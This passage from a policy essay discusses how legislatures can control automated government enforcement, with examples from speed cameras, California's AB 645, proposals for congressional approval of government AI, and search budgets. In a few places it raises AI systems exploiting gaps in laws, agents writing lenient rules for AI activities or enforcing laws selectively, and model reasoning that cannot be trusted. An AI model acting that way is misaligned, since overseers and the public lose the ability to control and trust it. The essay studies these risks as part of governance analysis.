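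Political scientists make a similar argument about countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore taxpayers. The comparison only partly supports the concern, because Norway, which already had strong elections, courts and a free press, remained a democracy after it found oil. A country that automated its enforcement while those institutions were weak would be taking a bigger risk.

A state that automated traffic fines would still depend on its citizens' work and taxes, but enforcement also depends heavily on their cooperation. A ruler who wants to ignore an election result needs police officers to clear the streets and officials to punish opponents. *Law-Following AI* counts the possibility that they will refuse as an important safeguard against tyranny. If software could freeze opponents' bank accounts, cancel their licences and issue their fines, the ruler would need far fewer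 people to cooperate.

Voting would still give citizens some power. Fresno's residents got rid of automated water fines without threatening to stop working or paying taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore most worrying for people who have no vote and countries where the government can safely ignore election results.

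## How a legislature could keep control of automated enforcement

Fresno's council controlled its water meters by forbidding fines based on them. A legislature that wants to keep an automated system running needs other controls. It can make more of the decisions itself in the statute and help decide which systems agencies use and for how long.

### More detailed statutes

*AI Will Write Complex Laws*, by Nathan Sanders and Schneier, predicted that AI would help legislators leave the executive less to decide. It cites research on federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 that measured how precisely each law divided power among the bodies carrying it out. Significant laws passed under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress, were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. A party that distrusts the president has good reason to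 specify in detail how a law will be carried out.

Detailed drafting takes staff, and legislators who lack staff often borrow text from lobbyists. A language model can quickly draft provisions on subjects as different as street lighting and farm machinery. It can also catch slips, such as when an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but leaves one out the last time. Drafting would therefore take little staff time, but legislators would still have to spend time bargaining over the details.

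Legislators may prefer not to keep this control, because AI makes precise laws easier to write but no more popular. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress has strong political incentives to be vague and leave hard decisions to officials. A member who votes for fines from 56 km/h has to defend that number, while a vote for "reasonable speed" offends almost nobody.

Even legislators who try to foresee every case will miss some. They could have an AI model test a draft traffic law against thousands of invented journeys, which would probably reveal cases such as a father driving his injured daughter to hospital. But O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, expects some gaps to remain and clever AI systems to be good at finding them.

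Longer laws also contain more mistakes. In 2015 the US Supreme Court decided whether four badly chosen words in the Affordable Care Act cut off health insurance subsidies in many states. More than seven million people could have lost their cover. The Court read the words in light of the whole Act and kept the subsidies, whereas a system that applied the sentence literally would have stopped them.

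A very detailed law can also reduce legislators' control if they can't understand it. Members of Congress already vote on bills hundreds of pages long that no single person fully understands. Kolt warns that AI might also write laws people can't comply with, for example by requiring precautions against an unfathomable number of risks. A traffic law could include a table with a separate tolerance for each of 4,000 streets. The agency would have no discretion, but whoever prepared the table could have given the opposition's districts the lowest tolerances without any member noticing.

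Legislators could use AI to search for such patterns, although Sanders and Schneier point out that the same tools can help people craft loopholes. In many parliamentary countries, ministries draft most bills, so the executive might write the table itself. Legislators would have more control with a short statute containing a few numbers they understood when they voted.

### Settings in the statute

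The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) sets many rules for speed cameras in a few pages. It lets six cities try them, with a maximum of 125 in Los Angeles and nine in the smallest city. The cameras can go only in school zones, in designated safety corridors and on streets with a record of racing or stunt driving. Each city must spread them across richer and poorer areas. An independent laboratory must calibrate every camera at least once a year, and drivers receive only warnings for the first 60 days. Cities may not pay the supplier per ticket or use facial recognition, and they have five business days to destroy any photograph that doesn't lead to a ticket.

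The fines start at $50 for driving 11 miles per hour over the limit and rise to $500 for driving at 100 miles per hour or more. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *California AB-645 Vehicles*, the law cuts fines by 80% for the poorest drivers and by half for others who earn less than 2.5 times the poverty level.

A short clause could do something similar for the speeding statute with the 50 km/h limit:

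1. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a camera system may fine only vehicles that it measures at 56 km/h or more, and must treat all of them alike.
2. All measurements of one vehicle within 30 minutes count as one violation.
3. Each January the national audit office sets the fine for the year. The fine is 20 euros divided by the share of violations that led to a fine in the previous year, up to a maximum of 200 euros.
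4. A driver who reports an emergency pays nothing until an official has considered the report, and the official may cancel the fine.

The driver whose ten readings ranged from 53 to 58 km/h would get one ticket. A mayor could no longer set the threshold at 65 in friendly districts and 51 everywhere else. The third provision lowers the fine as detection improves, so that a driver can expect to pay about the same for each violation:

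| Share of violations fined | Fine | Expected penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €200 (the maximum) | €10 |
| 10% | €200 | €20 |
| 50% | €40 | €20 |
| 100% | €20 | €20 |

An agency that catches every speeding driver collects no more per violation committed than one that catches a tenth of them, so it has little financial reason to add cameras. But if it fined every speeding driver and convinced the auditors that it had fined only half, it would double its income. To prevent this, the auditors would need to measure traffic themselves, at some expense.

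The formula also adjusts the fine too slowly. If police patrols caught 10% of violations last year and new cameras catch all of them this year, the fine stays at 200 euros until next January, and drivers face ten times the intended penalty until then. Parliament could fix this by starting every new camera network with a 20-euro fine.

The clause also doesn't limit where the cameras go, so the mayor could put them all in hostile districts. It leaves "emergency" undefined, and an official could read it very narrowly. It makes no exception for ambulances, whose drivers would have to report an emergency after every urgent trip. But an agency would gain nothing by employing too few people to read the reports, because drivers don't pay while they wait.

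Parliament could reduce the remaining uncertainty by enacting worked examples along with the clause, just as it might enact the code itself. Britain's Consumer Credit Act of 1974 has a schedule of examples that illustrate its terms. A speeding law could list the ten readings and state that they result in one fine. Before using its program, and again after every update, the agency would have to show that the program produced the enacted answers. A program could still pass every test and give the wrong result for a journey that the examples didn't cover.

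### Approval before an agency uses a system

O'Keefe proposes that Congress also vote on individual AI systems. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI would be most open to abuse. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Congress would ban AI from these functions by default, much as an existing law bans using the army for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

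To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a technical description, test results, the planned safeguards, and rules on who could operate the system and for what purpose. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law authorising that system. The law could limit the scale of the deployment, allow some later modifications and forbid others, and cancel the approval if the agency broke the conditions. Federal employees who wilfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

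O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate can ignore junior officials because each can do only limited harm, but one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. His main example is a system that searches camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications for signs of crime, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might uncover thousands of real crimes, but a malicious government could use it to investigate opponents and ignore allies. At a hearing, members could ask how the system behaves when the law is unclear, since that behavior is difficult to regulate in advance.

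At present a president can automate enforcement first and then veto any bill to restrict it. Under O'Keefe's default ban, the president would need Congress's agreement before starting, so deadlock would block automation rather than protect it. Congress could not instead reserve the right to reject deployments by resolution, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). But enacting the ban would require a president willing to sign it or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

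Deadlock could also keep useful systems out of government for years. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise. He replies that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and that today's Congress still takes part in major weapons purchases. He would create a congressional AI office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that each party had experts it trusted. Congress would also fund prototypes generously, because vendors might not otherwise develop a system that Congress could later reject.

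An executive could get around the scheme through its exemptions. O'Keefe would let agencies test systems without approval, and an agency might describe a nationwide programme as a test. He also suggests exempting "narrow" AI, because it seems unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilising scale. But a speed camera and a model that only scores asylum applications are both narrow, and changing one threshold in either could affect thousands of people. An exemption based on the number of people a system can penalise would be safer than one based on the type of AI.

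The criminal penalties might not deter officials much either, because the president could pardon anyone who broke the ban. Congress might also approve whatever the president asked for if the president's party controlled it. An expiry date on each approval would at least give a later Congress a chance to refuse.

### Reports, audits and expiry dates

Approval covers a system as the agency describes it before use, but the agency may change it afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send updates to congressional committees in real time, comply with subpoenas automatically or report abuses to Congress. They also ask whether a separate AI system could audit the government AI without revealing sensitive information. These are still research questions, but a simple version of real-time updates would already work for speed cameras. The software could notify a committee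 whenever somebody changed a threshold, so legislators would learn of the mayor's two thresholds on the day he set them.

The notices would cost little to send, but reading them would require staff. An agency could send a committee more data than it can review, or design the reports to omit anything embarrassing, so the statute should specify what the reports contain. The July 2023 version of the California bill, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 645 (Friedman)* (2023), required each city to report how many tickets went to poor drivers and how many violations it recorded in each ZIP code.

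Auditors must be able to inspect the system that actually issues the fines, and the people they audit must not be able to dismiss them. Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from the inside, lack that protection. O'Keefe and colleagues list mass firings of inspectors general among recent strains on the rule of law. They also question whether the inspectors and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, have the powers and skills to oversee AI. An auditor who reports to the legislature is harder for the executive to remove, but the executive can still delay her access.

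A legislature can give a system an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. California's speed-camera programme ends on 1 January 2032 unless the legislature extends it. The July 2023 bill also required the cameras on each street to achieve one of three results within 18 months: a reduction in the speed that 85% of vehicles stay at or below, a 20% drop in vehicles going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit, or a 20% drop in repeat violators. The first measure had no minimum, so a reduction of 0.1 miles per hour would apparently have been enough. A city could also avoid the test by adding physical measures to slow traffic.

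California has often begun automated enforcement with a trial. In 1995 it authorised red-light cameras for three years, and in 1998 it made them permanent. San Francisco's bus-mounted cameras, which photograph vehicles parked in transit lanes, began as a four-year pilot in 2007. They became permanent in 2015, after the city reported on how well they worked and how they affected privacy. Legislators may have found the evidence convincing, or they may have been reluctant to remove systems that cities had come to rely on.

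An agency can make lawmakers more reluctant to let a trial camera programme expire by cutting its human staff during the trial. If no patrols remain to replace the cameras, letting the programme expire means giving up enforcement. A legislature that wants a real choice would have to keep paying for some officers, which would use up part of the savings.

### Budgets for searches and penalties

Legislatures usually limit how much the police do by limiting their money, but this works less well as technology makes each search cheaper. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting the number of searches and seizures directly. If new software halves the cost of a search, a department that carried out 1,000 a week can afford 2,000. With a cap of 1,500, it would have to spend the rest of the savings on something else, such as training or community work.

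Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose the cap for police departments. A fixed cap could be dangerous during a crime wave, so they would make exceptions for emergencies and let the city council raise the limit quickly. They suggest that departments might also borrow from the next period, for example by giving up two future searches for one extra search now. Departments might save unused searches too, although they could then build up a reserve so large that the cap no longer mattered. If the city paid them for unused searches, they might do too little policing.

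The executive could weaken a budget by deciding what counts towards it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect creative accounting if the police decide which searches were emergencies. An outside body could review every claimed emergency, but the work might overwhelm it, so random checks may be more practical. AI makes the counting harder. If a plate reader checks a million cars and the police stop ten, that could count as ten searches or a million. Counting only the stops would leave the Border Patrol free to monitor everyone's route.

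Fines are easier to count. A city with a limit of 100,000 fines a year might reach it by October, after which drivers could speed without penalty. It could stay under the limit by fining only the fastest drivers, but then the city would be setting the threshold instead of the legislature. A limit also doesn't control who gets the fines, so the mayor could issue all 100,000 in districts that voted against him. It would work better alongside a rule like the first provision of the speeding clause, with limits on where the cameras go.

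### Delegation law

Courts can enforce some limits even if the legislature has written no rules about AI. Under American constitutional law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power. *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Coglianese and David Lehr, concludes that agencies can use machine learning, the training of statistical models on data, without violating this requirement or other established legal limits if they do so with care. A machine-learning system needs a precise mathematical objective, which is usually much clearer than the broad goals Congress gives to human officials.

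The argument that an automated enforcer has a clear objective is convincing, but Congress may not have chosen that objective. The IRS could have told its model to look for overclaimed credits or for total unpaid tax, and either instruction would have been precise. The requirement that Congress give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow is also a weak constraint in practice, because the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935.

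In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers the related question of when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. He compares it to Congress's problem of supervising agencies that know more than it does and may pursue their own goals. Administrative law addresses that problem by limiting what Congress can delegate and requiring agencies to follow certain procedures. In "major questions" cases, for instance, the Supreme Court requires Congress to be explicit if it wants to give an agency a highly significant power. A court might apply that doctrine to an agency that automated all immigration enforcement under a vague statute, but the outcome is hard to predict because the leading cases concerned what agencies could regulate, not how they carried out their work.

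Courts also require agencies to give their true reasons and consider the evidence, so judges can check a decision without being experts in the subject. Caputo thinks similar requirements could work for AI. He hopes researchers will learn to monitor a model's intermediate reasoning and internal workings well enough to provide more assurance than human agencies do. For now, courts would be unwise to rely on a model's stated reasoning.

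He would also have AI systems consider comments from the public, as American agencies must when they make rules. This process often takes months, so an agency that repeated it for every software update would always be using an old model. If it never did, an update could change how the system applied the law without anyone outside the agency having a say. The agency could instead invite comments on the thresholds and on the answers to a published set of test cases, and reopen the process whenever an update changed any of them. But judges can enforce such duties only if somebody sues, and Engstrom expects almost any American challenge to an algorithm that picks enforcement targets to fail.

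### One model in both branches

Several of these safeguards require legislators to use AI to draft statutes, search them for gaps or audit the agency. Those tools may run on the same model as the agency's system. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts legislation sharing a model with one that writes judicial opinions, and calls the result a "legal monoculture".

The same could happen between a legislature and an enforcement agency. Suppose a model wrongly counts only medical conditions as emergencies. The speeding statute it drafts therefore doesn't mention a driver escaping a wildfire. When a committee uses the model to check the draft for gaps, the model finds none. The agency's system, built on the same model, fines the driver, and an audit tool that also uses the model approves the fine.

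Using the same AI model to draft, enforce and audit a law has one advantage. If legislators rely on the model's reading that a statute excuses only medical emergencies when they vote for it, an enforcement system with the same reading will apply the law as they expected. But the public and the courts have only the text, and might reasonably read "emergency" to include a wildfire. When the drafting, enforcement and auditing systems all use the narrower reading, nobody has much reason to notice that the text can be read differently.

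The company that makes the model could also gain influence over both branches. Kolt warns that companies could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others for commercial reasons, and that an agent might write or enforce lenient rules for activities in which AI agents take part. A legislature could require that its drafting and audit tools use a model from a different developer than the agency's. This would catch some errors, but not errors that models from different developers share, such as the lean towards the government that Patel and colleagues found. Before the vote, the committee could also ask a few lawyers to decide some test cases without using AI, since one of them might think of the wildfire.
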